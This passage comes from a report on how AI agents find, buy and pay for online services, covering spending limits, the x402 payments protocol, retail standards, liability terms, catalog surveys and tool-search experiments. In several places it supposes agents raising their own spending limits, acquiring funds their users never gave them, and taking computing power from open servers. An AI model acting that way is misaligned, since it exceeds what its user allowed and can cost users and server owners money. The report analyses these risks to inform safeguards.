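| 20 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 66 (all providers listed in November 2026) | $3,300 | $6,600 |

A small website might use five providers, for hosting, a database, logins, email and visitor statistics. Very few projects would use all 66, and some services may not be available in the user's country. But the theoretical maximum grows whenever Stripe adds a provider. Banna counted 49 in an earlier announcement, *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. At $100 each, the maximum has since risen from $4,900 to $6,600 a month, without users changing any setting.

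Stripe's documentation describes no cap on the total. Stripe advises users to set a limit for each provider so that the limits add up to the intended budget. That works if the user knows in advance which providers the agent will choose, but the catalog was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary. A user could instead set a low global per-provider limit and raise it for a few chosen providers, which would in effect create a short approved list. With $50 for each of two providers and $5 for each of the other 64, the maximum would be $420 a month.

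An agent could still buy dozens of domains, the danger Cloudflare raised, because the $100 monthly limit applies to each provider separately. Four providers on Stripe's list offer domains (Cloudflare, Spaceship, Squarespace and WordPress.com). If a domain costs $10, an agent could buy ten a month from each, or 40 in total, without exceeding any limit.

The limit works better against a runaway process. Patrick Hughes, a developer whose warnings InfoQ reports, described an agent that keeps repeating a failed request, is charged each time, and spends $400 overnight on a $5 task. If all the charges came from one provider and the user had left the limit at $100, Stripe should stop them there. Repeating a request can also create a second paid resource. Companies using the Provisioning API can't yet mark a repeated request as a duplicate, so Stripe tells them not to resend one automatically when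 the outcome is unclear.

Free services don't count toward the limit. Kernel's free plan, for example, includes five concurrent browsers and $5 of credit a month. An agent could sign up for similar plans at several companies and gain a fair amount of computing power without spending anything. Kernel requires a verified email address only for its paid plans.

Reaching a limit doesn't necessarily shut anything down either. Kernel says that charges above the limit fail. Stripe warns companies using the Provisioning API not to assume that a service will then be deleted, or that it will keep running. The outcome depends on the provider, so a limit that a user set to contain an agent might take a website offline.

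The agent may also be able to raise the limit itself, because it uses the same command-line tool as the user, and one command in that tool raises the limit. Stripe's guide for the tool doesn't mention any check that a person is making the change, although Stripe may have one. If the agent's software allows it, a developer can block that command in the agent's settings.

### Paying per request with x402

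Opening an account makes sense for a database that will run for months, but it is a lot of effort for a single weather report. x402 lets an agent pay for one request at a time, with no account. The name comes from the code 402, which means "Payment Required" in HTTP, the system of messages that browsers and websites exchange.

Circle describes the exchange from the buyer's side. Circle issues USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar, which is a common means of payment in x402. Polygon, which runs a blockchain network, gives the server's side. Together they make five steps:

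1. **Request.** The agent asks a service for something, without paying.
2. **Price.** The service refuses with code 402 and sends a list of ways to pay. Each one gives a token, a blockchain, an amount and the seller's address.
3. **Signed authorization.** The agent's wallet, the software that holds its funds, picks an option and signs a payment for that amount. The agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
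4. **Settlement.** The service checks the payment and has it carried out on the blockchain, usually with the help of a company called a facilitator.
5. **Delivery.** The service returns the result, with a receipt.

A simplified price list for a one-cent weather report might look like this:

```json
{
  "accepts": [
    {
      "network": "eip155:8453",
      "asset": "USDC",
      "amount": "10000",
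      "payTo": "0xSELLER"
    }
  ]
}
```

The network code stands for Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started. The amount is in millionths of a dollar, so 10,000 is one cent.

A facilitator lets the seller take payment without dealing with a blockchain directly. The seller sends the facilitator one request to verify the payment that the buyer has signed and another to settle it, which the facilitator does by passing the payment on to the network. The facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation.

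Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed x402, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project* (Dautner, 2026) reported in July that American Express, Mastercard, Visa and Stripe had joined the foundation in charge of the protocol. The x402 project says the current version, its second, moved all payment data into message headers and made it easier to add optional extensions, one of which supports catalogs.

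With x402, the wallet's balance caps the user's total loss, an advantage over Stripe's protocol, which has no overall cap. An agent with $20 in its wallet can lose at most $20, however many sellers it deals with. The cap no longer holds if the wallet refills automatically, and nothing in the five steps prevents a single seller from getting all $20.

The same simplicity removes most of the human steps. Circle says "the payment is the authentication." The seller doesn't need to know who the user is, and there are no terms to accept on a sign-up page. Somebody has to put money in the wallet, but after that no person needs to be involved. If an agent acquired funds that its user hadn't given it, the protocol would have no way to detect this.

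The buyer also pays before seeing the result. A signed payment prevents the seller from charging more than the agreed amount, but the seller can still take the cent and return nonsense, and the exchange has no step for refunds. The loss on one request is tiny, and the agent can avoid that seller in the future, but the losses add up if the agent makes thousands of requests before checking the answers.

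### The Bazaar and Circle's marketplace

An agent has to find a seller before it can use x402. The x402 project has an extension called Bazaar that lets sellers describe their services and agents search for them. Each facilitator can run its own catalog, and Coinbase and a company called PayAI both do. The catalogs can include MCP tools as well as ordinary web services.

Almost anyone can list a service in Coinbase's catalog. According to Coinbase's *Configure discovery with the CDP SDK*, the service must be reachable, respond with code 402 and include a valid description in the Bazaar format. It becomes eligible for the catalog after one successful payment. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic.Market* explains that there is no registration form because Coinbase's facilitator collects the description while processing the payment.

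The required payment shows that the service could take money at least once, but it is weak evidence of demand, since a seller could presumably make the payment itself for a cent. Coinbase has a policy on what descriptions may contain and leaves out services that break it. It also selects a small group of services by hand and places them above the automatic listings, so an agent that favors the top results will mostly see services Coinbase picked.

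Circle's Agent Marketplace is smaller and more selective. It lists more than 600 services, and agents can search it without an account. Sellers apply through a form, and Circle currently reviews every application by hand, according to its *How-to*. The company plans to automate these reviews. After listing a service, Circle keeps checking the seller's wallet against sanctions lists, which name people and organizations that governments have barred from doing business, and drops the service if it stops responding.

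These checks should keep out dead listings, but they don't establish whether a service does what its description promises. A dishonest seller can still have a clean wallet and a reliable server. Circle's reviewers might catch such a seller when it applies, but once applications are automated, that will depend on what the software checks.

Unlike UDDI's operators, Coinbase and Circle have a business reason to maintain their catalogs. They gain when agents pay in USDC, so they have some interest in keeping out services that would put buyers off. They also gain from having many sellers, which may make them less selective. Surveys of the catalogs' contents can show what they look like in practice.

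### Standards for retail purchases

Several other standards cover ordinary shopping, where an agent buys shoes or groceries from an online store. Stores already have product listings and checkouts, so these standards focus on letting an agent use them and on proving that the buyer agreed to the purchase.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) gives agents a standard way to go through a store's checkout. An agent can browse the store's products, fill a cart, choose delivery and complete the purchase. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* lists Stripe, OpenAI and Meta as the protocol's makers.

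The agent can pay with the same type of token as in Stripe Projects, but with tighter limits. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the token works for one seller, expires after a set time and can be canceled. The agent sets the token's maximum to the total price of the purchase, which leaves nothing for a second one. In Stripe Projects, the limit covers whatever a provider charges during the month, so a second, unwanted purchase can go through.

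The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has a similar scope but also covers steps after the sale. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists its functions as finding out what a store supports, checking out, following an order, linking the buyer's identity and exchanging payment. In an example from Stripe, the agent starts a checkout with the seller and then shows the buyer a card form. After the buyer enters the card details and approves the purchase, the agent obtains a token and sends it to the seller.

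The main contribution of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the mandate, a signed record that serves as evidence of what the user has authorized the agent to buy. Zhu and Wang describe separate mandates for the checkout and the payment, along with receipts. The AP2 project presents the protocol as an extension to A2A and MCP, so other systems can handle the search for services. The protocol is still young. Version 0.1 was the initial specification, and by September 2026 researchers were analyzing the security of version 0.2.

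Visa and Mastercard have added their own tokens. When a customer authorizes an agent to shop, Stripe can obtain a token from either network that is limited to what the customer intended, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*. The agent can use it at many stores, which makes it more convenient than a token for one seller, and the card network checks each payment. How well the limit works depends heavily on how precisely the customer's intention is written down, because "office supplies up to $200" allows many purchases the customer never had in mind.

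Another standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, followed in October 2026.

| Standard | Discovery | Authorization | Payment | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe Projects | Stripe's catalog | Stripe vouches for the user; the provider creates or links an account | A token for each provider with a monthly limit | Sign-in, terms and payment method, mostly once |
| x402 | Catalogs such as the Bazaar and Circle's | The signed payment itself | Digital tokens from the agent's wallet | None in the protocol; somebody funds the wallet |
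| ACP | The store's product listings | A checkout session with the store | Can use a Stripe token for one seller and amount | The buyer supplies a payment method |
| UCP | The store publishes what it supports | A checkout, with the option to link the buyer's identity | Several methods, including Stripe's tokens | In Stripe's card example, the buyer approves the purchase |
| AP2 | Left to other systems | Signed mandates | A payment mandate accompanies the payment | The user authorizes the mandate |
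| Card networks' tokens | None | A token limited to the customer's intent | Card payment at many stores | The customer authorizes the agent |

These standards compete in some areas, but a single purchase can use several of them. Stripe's UCP example combines UCP's checkout with a Stripe token. For an agent that buys software services, the practical difference is when the user agrees. The user approves a particular purchase when the agent uses a token for a single cart or asks for approval at checkout. A monthly limit or a funded wallet instead lets the user agree to an amount and the agent decide later what to buy, so the agent can easily make unplanned purchases.

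### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

Stripe makes users of Stripe Projects responsible for everything their agents buy, "even if you did not authorize or review the transaction". This includes purchases that exceed the agent's authority and purchases caused by bugs or hallucinations (false statements generated by a language model). The only exception is a technical error on Stripe's side.

A user who wants a refund has to ask the provider. The provider is the seller and Stripe only passes on the payment, so Stripe has no obligation to settle disputes. The provider's own terms, which the agent may have accepted with `--accept-tos`, determine whether it gives a refund. Some purchases are also hard to reverse in practice. Hughes points out that domains and subscriptions "do not unwind" the way a software change does.

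Users must also declare that they are acting as a business or professional, not as a consumer. The terms rule out personal and household use, so a hobbyist who puts a family website online through Stripe Projects is breaking them. Many countries give consumers rights that a contract can't remove, and businesses usually have fewer of these rights.

This arrangement is defensible because the user chooses the agent, writes its instructions and can restrict what it does, while the provider sees only a valid order. If providers had to refund every purchase that a user later called a mistake, they might refuse to sell to agents. The arrangement is harder to defend when the provider's description misled the agent, because the user didn't write that description and probably never read it. Stripe's terms contain no exception for such cases, so the user would have to complain to the provider, which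 has the money.

With x402, whoever funded the wallet bears the loss unless the seller chooses to return the money. Buyers who pay by card are better off because they can ask the bank to reverse a charge. When a store accepts one of Stripe's tokens for a retail purchase, refunds work as they would for any other card payment. Stripe also tells the store how likely the payment is to end in a fraudulent dispute and recommends whether to block it, so disputes can presumably cost stores money.

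A mandate could help settle part of such a dispute. A valid signature shows that someone with the user's key approved a particular text and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the user understood the text, or that the signer was the user rather than someone who stole their phone.

A mandate's value as evidence also depends on how specific it is. Suppose the user in Cloudflare's demonstration had signed a mandate for "superseal.club, up to $30". Buying superseal.cc would plainly have violated it, and the user could have shown this to the registrar or the bank. If the mandate had been for "a domain for my site, up to $30", the same purchase would have complied, and the record would have supported the seller. Users are more likely to sign loose mandates when they want an agent to find services they don't know about, so the evidence will often be weakest for purchases made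 through catalogs.

A user may have to pay for a purchase even if they can prove that the agent broke its mandate. Under terms like Stripe's, the user has already agreed to cover purchases beyond the agent's authority, so the mandate would only document the mistake. A broken mandate would shift the cost to someone else only if the contract or the law provided for that.

Mandates and spending limits both apply to the purchase. Zhu and Wang argue that approving a payment doesn't determine what the agent will be able to do with the resource once it is delivered.

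## What surveys of live catalogs found

By mid-2026, Coinbase's x402 catalog listed more than 25,000 services, and blockchain registries held several hundred thousand agents. Researchers have checked catalogs like these by fetching catalog files, calling listed servers and tracing payments. Many of the listings were duplicates, placeholders or dead addresses, and most of the payments were between linked wallets.

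### Nine publishers of ARD catalogs

In July 2026, nine weeks after the draft came out, API Evangelist searched for ARD publishers and found nine, including Zapier, Airtable and Hugging Face. The search started from the site's own directory of companies that offer programming interfaces and covered 43,834 domains. About one in 4,200 of the domains that responded had a catalog.

Four of the catalogs passed ARD's official test, but none was fully correct. Four had no sample requests and two had no descriptions, which would make their services harder to find. API Evangelist checked 127 domains belonging to the eleven organizations listed as ARD contributors and found catalogs only from Hugging Face and Cisco. There were also no referrals between operators, and the public registry named in the draft's referral examples had no working address.

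Companies in a directory of programming interfaces are more likely than most to try a standard like ARD, so the share across the whole web was probably even lower. But the probe relied mainly on one directory, though it also found Roboflow, a publisher missing from that directory. It requested files under the original name, ai-catalog.json, so it could have missed companies that followed the newer guides and used ard.json. The count also predates version 0.91 of the specification and Google's ARD check for website owners, so the number of publishers has probably grown since.

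### Who made 136.7 million payments

x402 payments leave a public record on a blockchain, so researchers can count them without help from the buyers or sellers. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied payments on the Base network from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. They found 136.7 million, worth $44.1 million in total.

Payments on the blockchain aren't labeled as x402, so Ling and colleagues looked for signed USDC transfers of the kind x402 uses and kept those that went through one of 30 known facilitators. Without the facilitator requirement, the total would have been $772 million.

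It was harder to work out which payments came from real customers. Researchers who study fake trading usually look for automated behavior, identical amounts and very frequent transactions, but a genuine agent that pays a tenth of a cent per request behaves in the same way. Ling and colleagues therefore followed the money before and after each payment. They grouped wallets that had received their first funds from the same source, or whose addresses shared an improbable pattern of characters. Then they sorted the payments into three classes:

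| Class | What the record shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a group of wallets and never left it | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to the same linked group, but some money leaves the group | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The payment reached a recipient with no identified link to the payer | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

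Three wallets made almost all of the self-payments, about 27 million of them, in November 2025. All three stopped within the same two seconds.

The largest internal group belongs to an operator called lnpay. One funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main wallet. That wallet took in $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the funder. Because a little money left the group, Ling and colleagues classed these payments as internal.

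Payments like these cost the operator very little because the facilitator covers the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost facilitators about $356,000 in fees. Operators have a reason to make such payments because public websites rank x402 services by their number of completed payments. An agent that treated a high payment count as a sign of quality would rank lnpay, which has 23% of all payments, near the top.

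The largest facilitator began charging a fee per payment on January 1, 2026, and the number of daily payments fell sharply. Some of the large wallet groups were reducing their activity at about the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the fall the fee caused.

Genuine demand is between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure excludes only the fictitious payments. It includes the internal ones because a linked group might be a company that holds wallets for real customers and keeps its accounts on the blockchain. The lower figure counts only unattributed payments to services in Coinbase's catalog. The remaining unattributed payments, roughly $12.6 million, went to recipients that Ling and colleagues couldn't identify, which might be private services or ordinary wallets.

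Over the 280 days, the range averages $670 to $72,000 a day. Even the lower figure could be too high, because a seller might have paid itself from a wallet the researchers didn't link to it. The blockchain also doesn't show whether an AI agent or an ordinary script made a payment, or whether the seller delivered anything.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It counted 11.6 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, in data collected at the start of August 2026. The payments totaled $639,049, or about five and a half cents each. The paper described them as an active market but didn't test whether the buyers and sellers were independent.

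Jin and colleagues' average of 388,000 payments a day is well above the 145,500 that Ling and colleagues found for January to June. But Ling's team also traced a jump of about 395,000 payments a day in June to one payer and one recipient. If those two wallets were still busy in July, they could account for much of the market that Jin's team saw.

Jin and colleagues also found five sellers for every buyer, which they read as a sign of a broad seller base. Ling and colleagues studied a longer record and found about four payers for every recipient. A ratio that varies this much probably depends on which operators happen to be active, so it is weak evidence of how many services are really for sale.

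### Two publishers with three-quarters of the listings

Ling and colleagues also compared the Bazaar catalog that Coinbase runs with the payment record. In June 2026 it had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base. The number shrinks quickly under closer inspection:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings | 25,163 |
| Different payment addresses behind them | 811 |
| Addresses that had ever received an x402 payment | 624 |
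| Addresses that had earned at least $10 | 249 |

Half of the 624 addresses with any payments had earned $3.96 or less. The $10 cutoff is arbitrary, but the researchers chose it because a few dollars could easily come from the seller's own tests. A $100 cutoff would leave only 97 addresses.

A listing is supposed to require at least one successful payment, but 187 of the 811 addresses had none on record. They may have received their first payment on another network or been listed under different rules.

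Two publishers, lowpaymentfee.com and orbisapi.com, account for most of the duplication. They had 10,035 and 9,461 listings respectively, which together made up 77% of the catalog. Yet they had earned only about $2,234 between them, or 11 cents per listing.

The two publishers won't fill three-quarters of every results page, because agents search for something specific and Coinbase places a hand-picked group of services above the rest. But each extra listing is another chance to match a request, and publishing thousands from a template takes little effort. A registry could reduce this advantage by grouping listings that share a payment address. If an agent picked an address at random and then picked one of its listings, it would choose one of the two publishers about once in 400 tries.

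Ling and colleagues also sent one request, of the simplest type and without paying, to one address at each of the 910 hosts in the catalog. Of these hosts, 805 responded, but only 474 (52%) sent the price list that an x402 service is supposed to send. A service that was briefly down, or that accepts only another type of request, would have appeared not to work.

The sellers with the most listings did not earn the most. Ten payment addresses had at least 100 listings each, and all of them had earned less than $100,000. Six other addresses had earned more than $100,000, mostly from linked wallets, and none of them had more than 58 listings. An agent therefore could not have relied on either a seller's number of listings or its payment total to find a service that independent customers use.

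### Registered agents and bought reputations

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents on a blockchain, where anyone can look them up and review them. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and is meant to help an agent decide whether to trust a stranger. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on three networks up to May 13, 2026:

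| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

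An owner who registers an agent is supposed to link to a file that describes the agent and gives an address for its services. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link. Across the three networks, only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents had a valid file that listed at least one service. This count relies on what the files declare, so the number of working agents may be smaller, although the paper's abstract calls the services live.

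Many of the other registrations are probably harmless. Some platforms register identities in bulk and pass them on to their users, and an owner may want to reserve an identity before building the agent. But the registry doesn't distinguish these placeholders from working agents, so an agent that searches it has to check which entries work.

The reviews are a bigger problem. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a reviewer can submit almost any number, positive or negative. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, one new review can move the average to any target t, provided its value is

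v = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average score of 99.9. A single score of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 100 would help only a little. To raise an agent's average from m to t, an attacker would need n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect reviews, rounded up, where n is the number of existing reviews. If an agent has four reviews averaging 85, two perfect reviews would raise its average to 90 and cost about half a cent on Base. For the median agent, one perfect review would be enough, because most agents have so few reviews.

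An agent's owner isn't allowed to review it but can do so from a new wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent. On each network, at least 98.7% of reviews had no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses.

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first funds and grouped wallets with a common source. This can wrongly flag unrelated reviewers, such as two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange. Ling and colleagues, who used similar evidence for payments, warn that shared funding alone doesn't prove shared control.

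Coordination is more likely in the largest groups, given how their reviewers behaved. On BNB Smart Chain, one source had funded 20 reviewers who posted 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all reviews on that network. Of those 21,863 reviews, 73% gave a score of exactly 70. The exact percentages of fake reviewers are uncertain. Even if many of the flagged reviewers were honest, the average scores would be a poor guide, because one stranger can change them for less than a cent on two of the three networks.

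The standard's designers expected this weakness and warned against averaging everyone's reviews. They wanted each user of the registry to choose which reviewers to count, with help from outside services that rate reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services didn't exist yet. They didn't study whether anyone had lost money by relying on a fake score, so the harm so far is unknown.

By August, Jin and colleagues had counted 386,665 registered agents on 26 networks, and 20,922 of those agents listed an MCP service. They counted 29,172 agents on Ethereum and 40,591 on Base, fewer than Xiong and colleagues found in May, even though a blockchain doesn't delete old registrations. This is probably because Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public website's interface, which may filter entries, while Xiong and colleagues read the registrations directly from the blockchains.

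### MCP servers that answer, vanish or ask for a login

A program can test an MCP server by calling it. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried 179 listed servers and reached 76 (42.5%). These included 20 of the 29 servers (69%) from the official MCP Registry and 56 of the 150 (37%) from Smithery, a commercial directory that also hosts servers. Both did better than UDDI's public registry.

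Sohail chose 50 of the Smithery servers from the top of the popularity ranking, 50 from just below rank 200 and 50 from just below rank 1,000. If unpopular servers are more often abandoned, a random sample of the directory would have given a lower figure. The paper dates its measurements to June 2025, but the official registry opened that September, so the measurements must be more recent.

A working server may also stop responding within days. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) gathered addresses from eleven sources, including MCP directories, code-sharing sites and search engines for internet-connected machines, and scanned them four times in July 2026. Of the 464 servers that worked on July 21, 193 (41.6%) didn't respond three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as test versions and servers on developers' laptops. Some of the missing servers may have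 come back later. Even so, a registry that checked its entries once a week would usually list many unresponsive servers.

The studies seem to disagree badly about security. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found that 41% of servers required no login. Padilla reports that 91.8% lacked OAuth, and Sohail found 83% of reachable servers behind a login. Most of the disagreement comes from how the researchers found their servers and what they counted:

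| Study | Source of the servers | Servers | Open without any credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Search engines for internet-connected machines | 7,973 | 41% |
| Padilla, scan of July 21 | Eleven sources, including directories and search engines | 464 | 23% |
| Sohail | The official registry and Smithery | 76 | 9% |

A server without OAuth may still require a fixed password or key. In the sample from Zhou and colleagues, 29% of servers did, and about 70% in total lacked OAuth. Padilla's figure is higher, probably because the security tests, which covered 414 servers, left out those that required a login in reply to the first message. Sohail's sample is skewed toward servers that require a login, because Smithery puts its own login page in front of every server it hosts.

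Padilla's figure for open servers may be lower because the test was stricter. Padilla counted servers that let a stranger use a tool, while Zhou and colleagues counted those that let a stranger connect and see the tools. Some servers may show their tools to everyone but require a key to call one.

An agent that finds an open server can use it without an account, payment or approval. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone search more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal. Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to let anyone run commands on the server's machine without a login. An agent that needed more computing power could take it from such a server, even if neither the agent's user nor the server's owner had planned this. Padilla identified these tools largely from their names and descriptions,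 so some may be less powerful than they look.

Logins protect against this, but they also make a server harder to check. Sohail points out that a scanner without an account can't read the tool descriptions behind a login, so it can't look for hidden instructions in them before an agent connects. Servers with logins can also be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Many of these flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over an account.

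### Stores and payment companies

Less information is available about the standards for retail purchases. In *Explaining UCP*, Rijo (2026) reported that 26 sites had adopted the Universal Commerce Protocol by September 2026. More than 20 companies had endorsed the protocol when Google launched it in January, so the number of adopters was close to the number of early endorsers. These few sites could still handle many purchases, because Walmart and Target were among the first to use the protocol.

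*Agentic Payments Is Built for Agents* (2026), a December count by the directory APIs.io, covers 33 companies that sell payment services for agents. Of these, 79% ran an MCP server, compared with 14.5% of the other companies in the directory. None of the 33 published a machine-readable commerce document or answered with a live x402 price list, while 1.2% of the other companies did. But the same article describes one of the 33, AnyAPI, as accepting x402 payments for each request, so the check probably misses some working services.

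Ordinary stores often turn agents away before any of these standards matter. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, October 2026) reports on the websites of 555 merchants that two payment processors name as clients. Two programs that openly identified themselves as automated visited each home page, and at 105 sites (18.9%) neither could read it. The share was 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

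Agents that did get in had trouble working out the price. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues could determine the full cost of a purchase, including taxes and fees, at only 18 of the 330 merchants with an online store. At the rest, an agent with a strict budget would have to guess or give up. The results may not hold for an agent that works inside its user's own browser, because a website may treat the agent like any other visitor.

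### Why listings are a poor measure of use

In all of the open systems, adding an entry is easy. More entries may also benefit publishers, who get more chances to appear in search results, and registries, which look more successful. The number of listings mostly measures how easy it is to publish. Checking that a service responds removes the dead entries but doesn't show whether the remaining services have customers. Payments from buyers with no link to the seller would be better evidence, but Ling and colleagues could confirm only a small amount of those.

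The surveys also miss a lot of activity. They cover only services that anyone can find, so they leave out the private registries where companies keep their approved tools. They also leave out MCP servers that run on a user's own computer, which Padilla thinks may be the majority of MCP servers. Researchers can study x402 in detail because its payments are public, but only the companies involved can count what agents spend by card or through a system like Stripe Projects. Agents may therefore be acquiring far more through approved lists and ordinary payment methods than the open catalogs suggest.

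None of the surveys recorded what users had asked their agents to do, so they can't show how many purchases were unplanned. They do show that, in mid-2026, an agent searching the open catalogs couldn't safely treat a large number of listings, payments or good reviews as evidence that other customers had found a service useful.

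## Experiments on how agents search and choose

An agent searching a crowded catalog has to retrieve a suitable service and then choose it over the other results. Researchers have tested both steps, mostly with simulated money and a few hundred to a few thousand tools. They have also observed how coding agents choose vendors without a catalog.

### How a search ranks tools

The simplest searches compare words, and Anthropic offers developers two versions. In one, the model writes a pattern such as `get_.*_data`, which matches tools with names like `get_weather_data`. In the other, it writes an ordinary query, and a formula called BM25 ranks the tools by the words they share with the query. Both search tool names, descriptions and arguments.

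Word matching fails when the agent and the publisher use different words. A registry can compare embeddings instead, in four steps:

1. It converts each tool description into an embedding, a list of numbers also called a vector, and stores it.
2. When a query arrives, it converts the query into a vector in the same way.
3. It compares the query q with each description d by their cosine similarity, q·d / (|q||d|). The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.
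4. It sorts the tools by similarity and returns the top few.

The application then adds those tools' definitions to the context window, and the model picks one.

A single vector poorly summarizes a service that does many things. *GRAIL* (Xu, 2026) considers an agent with m unrelated skills whose vectors the registry averages. A request that matches one skill perfectly then has a dot-product score of only 1/m. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the score is higher, at 1/√m, but an agent with nine skills would still score only 0.33 and could rank below a specialist in something loosely related.

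GRAIL instead keeps a separate vector for each of the agent's sample requests and counts the best match. Xu tested it on 9,240 invented agents with 27,720 queries:

| Method | Right agent ranked first | Right agent in the top ten | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per agent | 43.9% | 76.8% | 0.01 seconds |
| A large language model picks from the list | 36.8% | 79.0% | 31 seconds |
| GRAIL | 71.5% | 91.5% | 0.4 seconds |

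Almost all of the improvement came from the separate vectors. GRAIL also uses a small language model to predict which category a request belongs to. Without that model, GRAIL still ranked the right agent first 71.2% of the time, and the search would have been much faster. Xu generated the queries from the agents, so every query had a matching agent, and in that respect the test was easier than searching a real catalog.

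When a registry scores a service only by its best-matching sample request, adding another cannot lower the score. Publishers therefore have a reason to list as many sample requests as the registry accepts.

### Search compared with loading everything

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, search improved accuracy less for the newer of the two models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports results on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a benchmark built on 36 MCP servers. Search left GPT-5.4's accuracy unchanged compared with loading every tool definition, but reduced token use by 47%.

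GPT-5.4 received a short list of the available tools and only had to look up their full definitions, whereas an agent that searches a public registry usually doesn't know what it contains. Still, for collections of this size, the main benefit of search now seems to be lower token use. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar saving. Loading every external tool had taken up to 40% of the agent's context window before the user typed anything, and search cut that to almost nothing.

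Developers who use Anthropic's built-in search currently can't also include sample calls in their tool definitions. In Anthropic's own tests, adding those samples raised accuracy from 72% to 90% on tools with complicated arguments.

Agents do better when they are given the tools they need than when they have to find them in a large catalog. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks from 121 live MCP servers. In the main test, each model received the tools it needed plus some distractors. A task counted as solved only if the model succeeded in three separate attempts, and the best model solved 51%. When models had to find the needed tools in the full catalog of 1,168, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points.

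Part of that fall may come from the scoring. Kamiński and colleagues replayed recorded server responses to give every model the same conditions, so an agent that found a suitable tool outside the recording got an error. Even so, a developer who knows which tools an agent will need should probably connect them directly and let the agent search for the rest.

### Needs that the request doesn't mention

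An agent can't find a tool if it doesn't realize it needs one. *SING* (2026), a paper on tool discovery, gives an example. A user asked for the moon phase in the year *The Haunting of Hill House* came out, on the month and day its author died. The agent searched several times for moon phases and once for general knowledge, but never for a tool that could identify the author and her date of death.

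In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026) combined 1,665 simulated retail tools with 232 tools from real MCP servers, then tested three recent models on 75 tasks from each group. In one retail task, a support worker has a shipment number and a customer's name and asks when the refund was completed. The agent has to get from the shipment to the order, then to the return request, an internal review, the refund and finally its completion time. Each step needs a different tool, and the later tools have little in common with the wording of the request.

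The results for the retail tasks show the percentage solved:

| What the model received | GPT-6-Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 tools from one search | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 250 tools from one search | 8% | 11% | 11% |
| Top 500 tools from one search | 19% | 31% | 23% |
| Repeated searches, with MCP-Zero | 19% | 37% | 32% |
| Repeated searches and separate trials, with BRIA | 23% | 37% | 39% |
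| Only the right tools | 76% | 100% | 100% |

In MCP-Zero, a 2025 method, the agent asks for more tools when it finds that it lacks one. Mazhar and colleagues' proposed method, BRIA, also searches again as needs arise. If several tools look plausible, it tries each one in a separate branch and keeps only the useful results, so failed attempts don't fill the main context window.

Finding the tools was the main difficulty, since two of the models solved every retail task when they had the right tools. But the scoring required an agent to call every tool in the reference solution, so a correct answer reached without one of those tools counted as a failure. BRIA's lead over MCP-Zero was small. With GPT-6-Luna, BRIA solved 17 tasks and MCP-Zero solved 14, though BRIA used less than half as many input tokens on the retail tasks.

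Search mattered less on the tasks with real servers. GPT-6-Luna scored 48 out of 100 with the top 50 tools, 62 with BRIA and 66 with only the right tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 90 with BRIA but 72 with only the right tools, so some of BRIA's advantage must come from how it uses tools rather than how it finds them.

Trying each candidate is sensible when the trials are free and harmless, and the real tools in this experiment could only read data. In a catalog of paid services, however, an agent that compared three registrars by trying each one might open three accounts, two of which the user would never need.

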